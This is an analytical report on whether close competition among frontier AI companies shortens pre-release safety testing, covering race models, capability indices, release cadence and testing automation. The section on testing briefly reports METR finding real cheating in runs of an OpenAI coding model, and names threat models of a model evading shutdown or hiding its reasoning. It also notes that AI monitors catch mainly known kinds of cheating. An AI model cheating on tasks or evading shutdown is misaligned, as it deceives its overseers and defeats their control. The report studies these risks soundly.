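# Does close competition make AI companies less careful before release? Rival explanations and how to test them

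## The claimed link between close competition and less caution

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a new model, they normally spend some time testing whether it could help someone cause harm, for example by making a biological weapon, and how well its safeguards hold. They may also give a few users early access, let outside organisations run tests, and publish a report on the results. Companies have mostly decided for themselves how much of this to do.

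People have long worried that AI companies take less care before release when rivals are close. OpenAI's Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), describes the company's fear of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

If close competition makes companies less careful, caution proxies should fall as competitive closeness rises. Competitive closeness is how small the capability gap is between a company and its nearest rivals at a given date. Caution proxies are observable stand-ins, such as days of testing or a published safety report, that researchers use because nobody can measure caution directly. Since 2023 the leading companies have drawn level in capability and some proxies have fallen, but it is much harder to establish whether the first change caused the second.

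### Why a thin lead should make a company less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the standard version of the argument as a game theory model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and some maximum, and then picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as disaster.

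Suppose that all teams can see each other's capabilities, and call the leader's margin over the runner-up Δ. If the leader works at safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by dropping its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which would give it an expected value of about *s* − Δ. If it doesn't overtake, the leader's project succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the runner-up. The runner-up therefore gains by overtaking when *s* − Δ is larger than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. To prevent this, the leader lowers its safety to Δ/*e*. If its lead is at least *e*, it can choose total safety without being overtaken.

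In the model, with enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows the leader to work at a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a one in five chance of disaster. If the lead is only 0.1, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to four in five. Safety falls because a rival can overcome a small lead by reducing its own precautions slightly, not because any team has become more reckless.

The result depends on what the teams know. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses its level of safety based on that and the number of teams, so the gap to the next team has no effect. If no team knows even its own capability, they all choose the same level. The prediction about closeness therefore applies only when every team's capability is public. AI companies are somewhere in between, because they can see how rivals' released models score on tests but not what those rivals have in-house.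 The model also has one race with one prize, whereas companies release AI models several times a year. It fits release decisions only loosely, since "winning" has to mean having the best product for a while and "safety" has to mean something like weeks of testing.

Later models also assume a shared danger but reach different conclusions about close competition. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms continually adjust their speed in response to each other. A safety threshold, which can be thought of as the state of safety research, rises at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is high, the only equilibrium is a pattern called pacing, and in the middle range either can occur. Under pacing, two tied firms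 hold back together as long as they are not too far above the threshold, while a firm that has fallen behind goes at full speed until it catches up. In this model, a tie therefore makes restraint possible, and the main concern is the firm that is behind.

The two papers also differ on how information affects caution. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that hides its progress until deployment can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

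Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes how close labs are from whether they can pull ahead. More labs make each lab race harder. But if every lab published its findings immediately, all of them would stay exactly level, and they would slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly, because speed could no longer give any lab a lead. In an illustrative calibration with three labs, the dangerous stretch of development lasts 18 months when labs race and 69 months under a common rule. Those numbers rest on assumed inputs, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

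None of this is evidence about what companies do, and the two later models cover the speed of development, not testing before release. They do show that "close" is too vague, so a researcher should record which company is behind as well as how small the gap is. Similarly, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which people played a simplified AI race, found that a player's position and the rival's earlier moves both influenced unsafe choices.

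### What the caution proxies miss

The most quoted proxy for caution is the testing window, the time between testers' first access to a model and its release. The window doesn't measure how much testing takes place, since a day of testing can mean three people typing questions or an automated suite running thousands of trials. The version tested also matters. According to OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, some of the red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) used a near-final checkpoint, a version saved shortly before the end of training. OpenAI judged that the conclusions still held for the version it launched. Testers who start on a checkpoint get a longer window than testers who wait for the finished model, and the extra days may be weak evidence of care.

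A safety report at launch, which companies usually call a system card, is easier to verify because anyone can check whether it was published. But a report can come out on time and still contain little. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* accompanied the release of o3 in April 2025 and stated that the company's safety advisers had found no "High" risk in any of three categories. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, said it had evaluated the same model "in a relatively short time" and with only simple tools around it, as TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reported. The release of o3 would therefore count as careful if measured by whether a report was published, but hasty if measured by days of testing.

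Outside testing is attractive because the testers don't sell the product. But the company still decides who gets access, for how long and to which version, and outside testers complained about this again in 2026. Knowing that a test took place also isn't enough to tell whether a bad result could have delayed the launch.

Staged access means that a company opens an AI model to a limited group before the general public. This is often a form of caution, because it gives people who defend computer networks time to fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. But in the model in *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), giving defenders this head start is also the best choice for the lab itself. A company might therefore stage a release out of self-interest, and continue to do so however close its rivals come. A company might also limit access because it is short of computing power, which would look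 much the same to outsiders.

### The Financial Times report of April 2025

The best-known evidence for the link is a Financial Times report of 11 April 2025, which said that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary by Investing.com. Testers had six months with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, but only days with o3, which was about to launch when the report appeared. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week.

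Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* cites a person familiar with the GPT-4 tests, who said testers found dangerous capabilities two months in. With the methods used then, a few days of testing would have ended long before that discovery.

The sources also said OpenAI's motive was to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI had committed to misuse tests that use custom data and extra training to see how dangerous a model can become, but it had reportedly run them only on older, weaker models. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems at OpenAI, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI pointed to automated testing and said the checkpoints its testers used were almost identical to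 the final models. In the reply The Decoder reports, OpenAI did not deny that the testing window had shrunk.

The report draws on eight sources, which is a lot for a story of this kind, and METR's on-the-record remark about o3 supports the part about short access. But the sources are anonymous and all speak about one company, and the report compares two endpoints with little in between. Windows Central writes of "up to" six months for GPT-4, so the comparison may be between the longest testing window on one side and something near the shortest on the other. The claim about motive comes from people who did the testing or knew of it, and they may not have been present when the launch date was set.

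Windows Central provides an intermediate data point. It cites an earlier report that in 2024 OpenAI rushed the launch of GPT-4o and sent launch party invitations before its safety team had run the tests. If the report is right, the squeeze on safety testing began at least about eleven months before o3's release, and a good explanation has to account for that timing too.

### Measuring how close the companies are

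The most convenient measure of closeness is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI computes by combining scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number per model. Hard tests provide more information about strong models than easy ones do. The scale is arbitrary, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. A 10-point gap should mean as much at the bottom of the scale as at the top.

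GPT-4 topped this index for 352 days. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to lead the index up to June 2026. These 17 models held the lead for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* interprets the figures as a sign of much fiercer competition and describes the lead as having "changed hands" 17 times.

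That wording goes too far, because many of the models that lost first place were replaced by another model from the same company. OpenAI's o3-pro took the lead on 10 June 2025, GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August, and GPT-5 Pro followed in October. Google then took the lead with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. OpenAI had therefore led for more than five months without a break, though three of its models held first place in that time. Race models describe competition between companies, so the seven-week figure overstates how often the relevant lead changes. Epoch AI adds that it counts any increase as a change at the top, even one within the margin of error.

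Gaps between companies' scores are a better measure of close competition than lead changes, and Epoch AI's table of scores allows a rough calculation for the two models in the Financial Times report. GPT-4 scored 125.8, about 11 points above the best earlier model from another company in the table, Google's unreleased PaLM (114.6). o3 scored 146.8, less than 3 points above Google's earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.0). Scores for the oldest models are very noisy, but the gap clearly narrowed. The top scores were still close in September 2026, when Epoch AI's *Data Insights* listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. A different index, by Artificial Analysis (2026), ranked those two in the opposite order that month.

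The ECI has other weaknesses for this purpose. Epoch refits it as new models and tests come in, so old scores shift a little, and developers can train towards the benchmarks. It also covers only models that companies have already released, but a manager who sets a launch date acts on a guess about what rivals will release next month, which no index records.

### Three ways to misread the pattern

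From GPT-4 to o3, the gap fell from about 11 points to 3, and the testing window shrank from months to days. The race model predicts this pattern, but so do several other explanations. A simple diagram helps to distinguish them.

The claim is that close rivals make a company less careful. A diagram of this claim has one dot for closeness and another for caution, with an arrow from closeness to caution.

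A third dot above them can represent new training methods, with an arrow from it to each of the other two. If the new methods helped laggards catch up cheaply and also let every company ship modest upgrades that need less testing, closeness would rise and testing windows would shrink even if no company reacted to its rivals. The new methods would then be a confounder, a third factor that affects both closeness and caution. Discussions of confounders usually focus on those that make two quantities move together, but a confounder can also hide a real link if it raises caution while closeness lowers it.

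In the race model, the launch schedule is a mediator, a step on the path from cause to effect. Close rivals lead managers to bring the launch forward, which leaves less time for tests. Comparing only releases with equally tight schedules, as if the schedule were a confounder, would hold fixed the means by which competition reduces caution. The comparison would then find little effect even if the race model were right.

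The diagram also needs a second arrow, from caution back to closeness. A company that skips a month of testing ships a month sooner, and a trailing company that does this repeatedly will close the gap. This is reverse causality, where less caution produces closer competition, and it can operate at the same time as the first effect.

Frequent releases can play either of two causal roles. They are a mediator if a company releases often because it fears rivals, and a confounder if it does so because new methods have become available. Researchers cannot tell which from the release dates alone; they also need to know why the company moved the date.

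### Why two falling lines prove so little

Apart from any particular confounder, two quantities that both trend over time will usually be correlated, even if neither affects the other. In the invented series below, the gap between two companies and the testing window both shrink over seven half-years.

| Half-year | Gap (points) | Testing window (days) | Change in gap | Change in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
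| 1 | 14 | 150 | | |
| 2 | 13 | 120 | −1 | −30 |
| 3 | 10 | 105 | −3 | −15 |
| 4 | 9 | 95 | −1 | −10 |
| 5 | 7 | 75 | −2 | −20 |
| 6 | 4 | 50 | −3 | −25 |
| 7 | 2 | 30 | −2 | −20 |

The correlation between the gap and the window is 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. This supports the race model less than it seems to, because almost any two steadily falling series would give a similar figure. For example, replacing the gap with the price of a unit of computing power would barely lower the correlation.

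The last two columns are more informative. If close competition shortens testing, the window should shrink most in the half-years when the gap closes fastest. The window fell by 15 and 25 days in the two half-years when the gap closed by 3 points, and by 30 and 10 days in the two when it closed by only 1 point. The average is 20 days in both cases. The correlation between the changes is exactly zero, so the two series are related only through their shared downward drift.

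Taking changes removes a steady common trend, but not a confounder that jumps at the same moments as the gap. It can also hide a real effect, for instance if companies respond to a narrowing gap only a year later, or if a slow build-up of pressure matters more than any single half-year. Measurement error also becomes a bigger problem, because an error of two points in the ECI is small compared with a fall from 14 to 2 but twice the size of a change of 1. With six changes, a correlation has to reach about 0.8 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. A correlation of zero, like the one above, would fail to support the race model but would not refute it.

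The real data are sparser than the invented data. Testing windows are public for only some models, and the size of the gap between companies depends on the index used. Five rival explanations fit the record equally well or could be hiding a true effect. First, companies may test for fewer days because they release more often and in smaller steps; *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) puts the median time between a leading lab's successive benchmark advances at roughly 2.6 to 4.8 months. Second, testing may have become faster, as OpenAI says of its automated tests, so companies can now check as much in a short window as they once did in a long one. Third, regulation may change how careful companies are at times unrelated to competition. The main example is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's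 AI Act. Fourth, more dangerous models give companies a reason to slow down just as competition tightens. OpenAI cited the growing risks of developing and testing its models when it paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026. Fifth, less testing may have caused the close competition, if some of the leading companies caught up by testing less and releasing sooner.

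## Faster and smaller releases

A testing window can shrink without any loss of care. A company that used to launch one large model a year may now launch several small updates, each with less new material to test. Statisticians call this a composition effect, because the average testing window shrinks as small updates make up more of the releases, even though the company tests a release of any given size as it did before.

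Suppose a company releases one model that scores 12 ECI points above its predecessor, and tests it for 120 days. The next year it gains another 12 points in six releases of 2 points each, and tests each one for 20 days. Testing per release has fallen by 83 percent, from 120 days to 20. But the company still tests for 10 days per point of new capability and 120 days over the year.

Days per release equal days per point times points per release. If the composition effect explains the whole trend, only points per release have fallen. If companies have also become less careful, days per point should have fallen too.

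By a rough calculation, smaller steps between models can explain only a small part of the drop in testing time reported by the Financial Times, from six months for GPT-4 to one week for o3. Epoch AI scores o3 about 4 points above o1, the best model OpenAI had released before it. For the number of testing days per point to have stayed the same, GPT-4 would have had to score more than 100 points above its own predecessor. The whole climb from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro, three years later, is about 35 points. Even if testing had taken three months for GPT-4 and two weeks for o3, GPT-4's step would have had to be 28 points, and it scores only about 8 points above a late-2023 version of GPT-3.5. The original GPT-3.5 was probably weaker, but hardly by another 20 points. The rest of the drop has to come from faster testing, less testing or errors in the reported figures.

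### How often companies release

A chart supposedly made by the investment firm ARK gives the median gap between OpenAI's releases as 170.5 days in 2023 and 49 days in early 2026, and shows no such steady fall at Anthropic. Epoch AI's release dates and ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 reproduce both OpenAI figures, but each is based on very few gaps. The 2023 figure is the midpoint of two gaps, 104 days from ChatGPT to GPT-4 and 237 days from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo. The 2026 figure is the median of three gaps of 56, 28 and 49 days.

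Anthropic seems to be an exception only because the chart leaves out the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. The chart gives Anthropic a median gap of 168 days in 2024, which matches Epoch AI's dates only without that model. The model scored 3 points higher than anything Anthropic had released before, so there is no good reason to leave it out. Including it lowers the median to 108 days, and Anthropic's gaps then shrink every year too.

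The table below gives the median time between each company's main releases and the median gain in ECI points from one to the next. It leaves out smaller versions, Pro versions and a few side releases such as GPT-4.1.

| Year | OpenAI: gap (days) | OpenAI: gain (points) | Anthropic: gap (days) | Anthropic: gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 170.5 | – | 126 | – |
| 2024 | 122 | 6.9 | 108 | 4.3 |
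| 2025 | 84 | 2.9 | 75 | 2.5 |
| 2026, to mid-June | 49 | 2.1 | 56 | 2.3 |

Both companies now release more often and in smaller steps, as the composition explanation requires. But each number is based on only two to five releases, and most of the recent gains are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. For instance, Epoch AI's range for GPT-5.5 is 156 to 166, and GPT-5.1 scores slightly below GPT-5.

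Google's Pro models don't follow this pattern. Starting with Gemini 1.0 Pro in December 2023, the gaps between releases were 71, 356, 48, 238 and 93 days, and by mid-June 2026 another 117 days had passed without a new Pro model.

Counts that pool companies exaggerate the speed-up. Segreto, in *The Release Clock*, put the average gap between flagship releases from seven labs at 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. But seven labs that each release a model every 56 days together release one every 8 days on average, and the pooled gap shrinks whenever another lab joins, even if no lab speeds up. The pace may also have levelled off, since the venture investor Tunguz found no upward trend in the major labs' monthly releases from November 2025 onwards.

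### Why only some companies sped up

SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counts major releases by five companies from early 2023 to June 2026. Anthropic had 13, OpenAI 11, Google 8, Meta 7 and DeepSeek 5. Only Anthropic and OpenAI sped up, with Anthropic's yearly rate roughly tripling and OpenAI's more than doubling. Google's rate stayed flat until a burst in the spring of 2026, DeepSeek's was steady, and Meta's fell to zero.

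SwiftAlerts' count omits Muse Spark, a Meta model that Epoch AI lists in April 2026, so Meta's rate should be one, not zero. It also leaves out minor updates, which matter most for the composition effect. LM Market Cap's *Model Release Velocity*, a tracker that defines a release much more broadly, shows DeepSeek speeding up too, from an overall average of 0.7 models a month to 1.7 in the latest 90 days. The result for OpenAI and Anthropic holds under both counts.

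A race explanation must account for why rivalry sped up OpenAI and Anthropic but not the other companies. One possible answer is that only these two are in a close race. In June 2026 Epoch AI scored OpenAI's best model at 161.3 and Anthropic's at 161.0, followed by Google's at 155.1, Meta's at 154.6 and DeepSeek's at 149.7. In Armstrong and colleagues' theoretical model, a team that is far enough behind can't overtake even if it drops all precautions, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's, the laggard is the one that races. Researchers could explain any pattern by choosing whichever theoretical model fits each company, so they need to commit to a prediction about laggards before they look at the release dates.

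Lagging companies may also be trying to speed up and failing. Fortune (2026) described Google's pace of model development as lagging, even though Google had announced in May that it aimed to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June. Release dates show only what a company managed to ship, and a company under heavy pressure can still be slow. A count of releases can't show whether such a company cuts its tests to make up time, which is what matters for caution.

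Meta is a useful comparison because, unlike OpenAI, it waited a year between Llama 4 and Muse Spark, which scored more than 21 points higher. If the size of an update determines how long a company tests it, Meta should have tested Muse Spark for far longer than OpenAI tests a 2-point update. If both companies tested for about the same length of time, the composition effect would be a much less plausible explanation.

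SwiftAlerts made its count to test a different idea. The business professor Ethan Mollick had suggested that companies whose AI systems help build the next ones should ship faster over time, while the others fall behind. This would be another confounder, since it would change both the pace of releases and the gaps between companies without anyone reacting to a rival. As SwiftAlerts points out, more money, better management or a decision to ship more often would produce the same pattern.

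### OpenAI's reason for releasing more often

OpenAI gives a technical reason for faster and smaller releases in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It says advances in reasoning (training models to work through a problem before they answer) let it improve models more frequently and "sometimes without major new training runs". A model improved without such a run is an incremental release. OpenAI responds to the faster pace by relying more on automated evaluations.

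Independent data support part of this account. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) fitted curves to four measures of capability. On three of them the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The result held when Epoch AI corrected for more frequent releases, which can look like faster progress. Epoch AI cautions that companies changed several other things in the same few months, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

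But faster progress doesn't explain why each release improves less. A company that improves twice as fast can make equally large releases twice as often, or releases twice as large at the old interval. OpenAI's typical gain per release instead fell from 6.9 points in 2024 to 2.1 in 2026. The new methods made this possible, but OpenAI still had to decide to release each gain immediately instead of combining several in one launch.

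Competition is an obvious motive for that decision. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that companies recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before rivals catch up, so every week of delay is expensive. Caution is another motive. OpenAI (2023) said that "iterative deployment", releasing models step by step and learning from how people use them, had improved its safety work.

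The timing doesn't fit the technical reason perfectly either. OpenAI reportedly rushed its tests of GPT-4o in May 2024, four months before it released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, and 189 days after GPT-4 Turbo first appeared. Neither reasoning methods nor a crowded release calendar can explain the reported rush.

### Small steps can add up untested

Testing each model in proportion to its gain is safe only if the company also tracks the total gain since its last full tests. Suppose a company runs its full tests on any model that scores at least 3 points higher than its predecessor, and a lighter check on the rest. After six releases that each gain 2 points, its newest model would be 12 points above the last fully tested one, and none of the six would have had the full tests. If the company instead measured each gain from the last fully tested model, it would run the full tests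 on every second release.

OpenAI's early rules had a similar safeguard. In the 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on testing for and guarding against severe harm, OpenAI promised to run evaluations as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability. This included whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) had more than doubled.

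OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has no such number. It covers every frontier model the company plans to release, but incremental updates only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". According to a footnote, when OpenAI fine-tunes a model below the "High" risk threshold (trains it further on a narrower set of data), the resulting model will ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in capability.

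How much this matters depends on which releases count as frontier models. If GPT-5.4 counts as one, it gets the automated tests however small its gain. An update that OpenAI considers too minor for that label may not get them, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. The risk that small gains add up untested is therefore greatest for minor updates, which outsiders hear least about.

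### The dispute over fine-tuned models

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that the 2025 framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. According to Fortune (2025), he wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he was happy overall to see the framework updated.

Adler is right that OpenAI dropped the commitment for most models. In 2023 OpenAI committed to testing versions fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse, with no safeguards in place. Under the 2025 framework, testers use the strongest settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses. The framework mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what to do if OpenAI is going to publish the model's weights, the numbers needed to run or retrain it. None of the twelve entries in the list of changes at the end of the document mentions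 the dropped commitment, so "quietly" seems fair too.

The old commitment was about how hard testers should push a model, and it applied to large new models as much as to minor ones. The dispute is therefore not just about small updates, though companies often make those by fine-tuning. OpenAI's narrower rule has some logic, because outsiders can't freely retrain a model whose weights stay with the company. If OpenAI later lets customers fine-tune a model, the framework can require a new assessment. The weak point is that someone might steal the weights and retrain the model themselves.

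The old commitment also took more work to meet as releases became more frequent, since it required OpenAI to build special misuse versions of each new model. According to the Financial Times report, OpenAI was already failing to meet it in full. Neither the composition effect nor a count of testing days would capture this kind of cut, because it changes what testers do with their time. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the 2025 rules may not last.

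### Cadence as a confounder or a mediator

Comparing only models released at a similar pace makes sense if release pace is a confounder, but it hides part of competition's effect on care before release if pace is a mediator.

Suppose that close competition shortens the gap between releases by 60 days, and that every 10 days off the gap removes 4 days of testing. Suppose competition also cuts 6 days of testing directly, for example because managers rush the testers. The faster pace then removes 24 days of testing, for a total loss of 30. Because cadence is a mediator here, comparing models released at the same pace would show only the 6 days and miss four fifths of the effect.

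Now suppose that new training methods, not rivals, shortened the gap between releases by the same 60 days, just as the companies drew level. The new methods are then a confounder that acts through the pace of releases. The effect of competition is only 6 days, but a comparison that ignored the pace of releases would put it at 30. If rivals and new methods each caused half of the speed-up, the effect of competition would be 18 days.

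Researchers should therefore make the comparison both ways and treat the two results as a range. The range could still be misleading if something else affects both pace and testing. For example, a worrying test result can make a company delay a release and test it for longer.

Both causes probably played a part at OpenAI. Reasoning methods made small, frequent releases possible, and these were attractive because a model brings in worthwhile revenue for only a short time. Google is some evidence that methods aren't the full explanation, because it also builds reasoning models and the gaps between its Pro models haven't fallen steadily.

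### Better measures of testing

Three measures could replace days per release and reduce the composition effect: testing per ECI point, testing of new base models only, and total testing per year. The table applies the first and third to four invented years, starting with the two from the earlier example.

| Releases in the year | Days per release | Days per point | Days per year |
|---|---|---|---|
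| One of 12 points, tested for 120 days | 120 | 10 | 120 |
| Six of 2 points, tested for 20 days each | 20 | 10 | 120 |
| Six of 2 points, tested for 5 days each | 5 | 2.5 | 30 |
| Six of 4 points, tested for 20 days each | 20 | 5 | 120 |

Days of testing per point separates the second year, when only the size of the releases changed, from the third, when testing was cut back. But it works badly for single releases. GPT-5.4 gained only 0.4 points over its predecessor, so 20 days of testing would come to more than 50 days per point. The same 20 days would come to about 8 days per point for GPT-5.5, and to a negative number for GPT-5.1, which scored lower than its predecessor. Dividing a year's total days by its total points removes most of this noise. A harder problem is that the ECI measures general capability, and a model can gain very little on it while becoming much better at hacking.

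Counting only new base models, those from a major new training run, would keep the releases comparable. (The EU Code similarly sets lighter duties for models that resemble ones a company has already assessed.) But it could exclude some of the most important releases. GPT-4.5, the largest model in OpenAI's GPT series, would certainly count, but o1 might not, even though it came out earlier and scored 5 points higher. A better filter is the size of the gain. Tunguz counted only releases that raised the top score on Artificial Analysis' index by at least 3 points, and found one about every three and a half months.

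Total testing per year is the simplest of the three measures, and small steps can't distort it. However, it doesn't distinguish between the second and fourth years in the table, when the company does the same amount of testing but makes twice as much progress in one as in the other. Calculating it also requires knowing the testing window for every release, including minor updates for which companies may publish nothing.

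All three treat six short tests as equal to one long one, which gives short tests too much credit. Testers who know the previous version have a head start, but a company that never tests for more than 20 days at a time may miss dangers that take as long to find as those in GPT-4 reportedly did, however many tests it runs. A study could account for this by recording each year's longest single testing window alongside the yearly total of days per point.

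## Changes in how companies test their models

Measuring care by days of testing assumes that a day of testing achieves as much in 2026 as it did in 2023. If companies have become better at testing, they could have shortened the testing period without becoming less careful.

The reported testing window shrank by a factor of about 26 between GPT-4 and o3, while GPT-4 was perhaps two to four times as big a step in capability as o3. For OpenAI to have taken equal care per point of capability gain, its testing must have become roughly 6 to 13 times as fast.

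### How testing gets faster

The main change is automation. An automated suite sends a model thousands of stored tasks, and a program or another AI model grades the results, whereas a manual tester writes a request, reads the answer and decides what to try next. In November 2025, METR used a monitor built on GPT-5 to look for cheating in 385 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The monitor flagged 27 runs, so METR's staff had to check only 7 percent of the runs by hand, and they judged 14 of them to be real cheating. In a separate check, the monitor had caught 95 percent of known cases, but those were kinds of cheating that people had already seen.

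Companies can also start testing on a checkpoint saved before the model is finished. A former technical employee called this bad practice, according to The Decoder, although OpenAI considers the differences between a checkpoint and the finished model small. Fortune (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who said most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact checkpoint, test setup and run. The spokesperson was referring to GPT-6 Astra's capability scores, but on a safety test, a few points could matter if a model is close to a danger threshold.

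METR's work on Codex-Max shows both the gain and the risk. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November, and learned on 11 November that the newer one was final. The next day it heard that a bug might have affected that version and that it should ideally repeat its tests. It still had a preliminary report ready on 14 November, which would have been hard without an automated suite. But all its results for the final model date from after the bug notice, so at most one of its two weeks of access produced usable results.

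Testers can also reuse threat models, which describe how an AI system could cause a particular kind of harm. METR examined Codex-Max for the same two dangers it had considered for GPT-5: speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold, and surviving on its own while evading shutdown. It had already judged that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create either danger, so it mainly had to confirm that Codex-Max was a small improvement. It relied partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist, which covered, for example, whether training had encouraged the model to hide its reasoning. METR did not independently verify the answers.

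Standing agreements with outside testers reduce the time spent negotiating access and confidentiality. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a four-week exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI could update the answers it had given for the exercise. Testers who already know a company's models and staff can also start faster, and the weeks they spent gaining that knowledge don't count towards any testing window.

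### OpenAI's account

OpenAI says it relies on slower, expert-led "deep dives" to check that its fast automated evaluations measure the right things.

OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke responded to the Financial Times report by defending the company's balance of speed and thoroughness, and the company also cited efficiency gains from automation. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said that no common standard requires the missing fine-tuning tests and that it documents its methods openly. In these replies, OpenAI didn't disclose how many tests it ran on GPT-4 or o3, or how many hours its experts spent, so outsiders can't tell whether the efficiency gains made up for the lost weeks of testing.

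According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the company used about 700,000 GPU hours for automated red teaming of a later model before general release, measured in hours on Nvidia's A100 chip. That equals about 4,200 such chips running for a full week. GPU hours capture effort that a count of days would mostly miss, but they don't measure how much the red teaming found.

### What speeds up and what doesn't

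Suppose a company's testers make 1,000 manual runs a week for 26 weeks, or 26,000 in total. A few years later, an automated suite makes 50,000 runs in one week. The testing period has shrunk by 96 percent, but the number of runs has nearly doubled. If a fault appears at random in one run out of 10,000, the manual testers have a 93 percent chance of seeing it, and the automated suite has a 99 percent chance.

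This calculation assumes that every run is equally likely to expose the fault. But an automated suite mostly repeats questions somebody has already thought of, whereas manual testers can read each week's results and try something new the next week. The manual testers in the example can change direction 25 times. The company with the one-week window has far fewer chances, however many runs it makes.

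The problems that testers reportedly found in GPT-4 after two months are a good test of whether the number of runs or the time to learn what to ask matters more. In two months, the manual testers in the example would have made about 9,000 runs, and the automated suite would exceed that number on its second day. If finding the problems only takes enough runs, two months of work can now be done in two days. But if testers first have to learn what to ask, one week is far too short. In Windows Central's quotes, the anonymous source for the GPT-4 story doesn't explain why it took two months.

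Once testers have found a problem, they can add a test for it to the suite and check the next model for it within hours. A mature testing process therefore saves time when checking for known problems, but saves little in finding new ones.

Even a small amount of slow work limits how short testing can get. If a quarter of the original 26 weeks went into exploration that no machine could speed up, testing would still take six and a half weeks even if everything else took no time. Testing could fit into one week only if the slow part was no more than about 4 percent of the original work. A company could get around this limit by hiring more experts to explore in parallel or starting the exploration before the testing window opens.

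Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, reach a similar conclusion about outside testers. They argue that testers with three weeks or less can use existing tools to find obvious weaknesses, but usually lack the time to design new methods or repeat failed tests. They base this on published evaluation reports, other research and discussions with experts, not on a comparison of what testers found in short and long windows. They also point out that the model may change so much during a long window that testers end up assessing a different version from the one the company releases.

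### Complaints from outside testers

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, is the strongest evidence against the idea that testing has just become more efficient. Some outside testers said they had far less time to test models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Testers often had to share a single access point and quickly hit its usage limits.

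Usage limits take away the advantage of automation. With a limit of 500 runs a day, a tester who has access for one week can make 3,500 runs, or 7 percent of what the automated suite in the example does in the same time. A company's own testers may not face such a limit. Automation could therefore explain why a company needs less time for its internal tests, but not why outside testers would need less.

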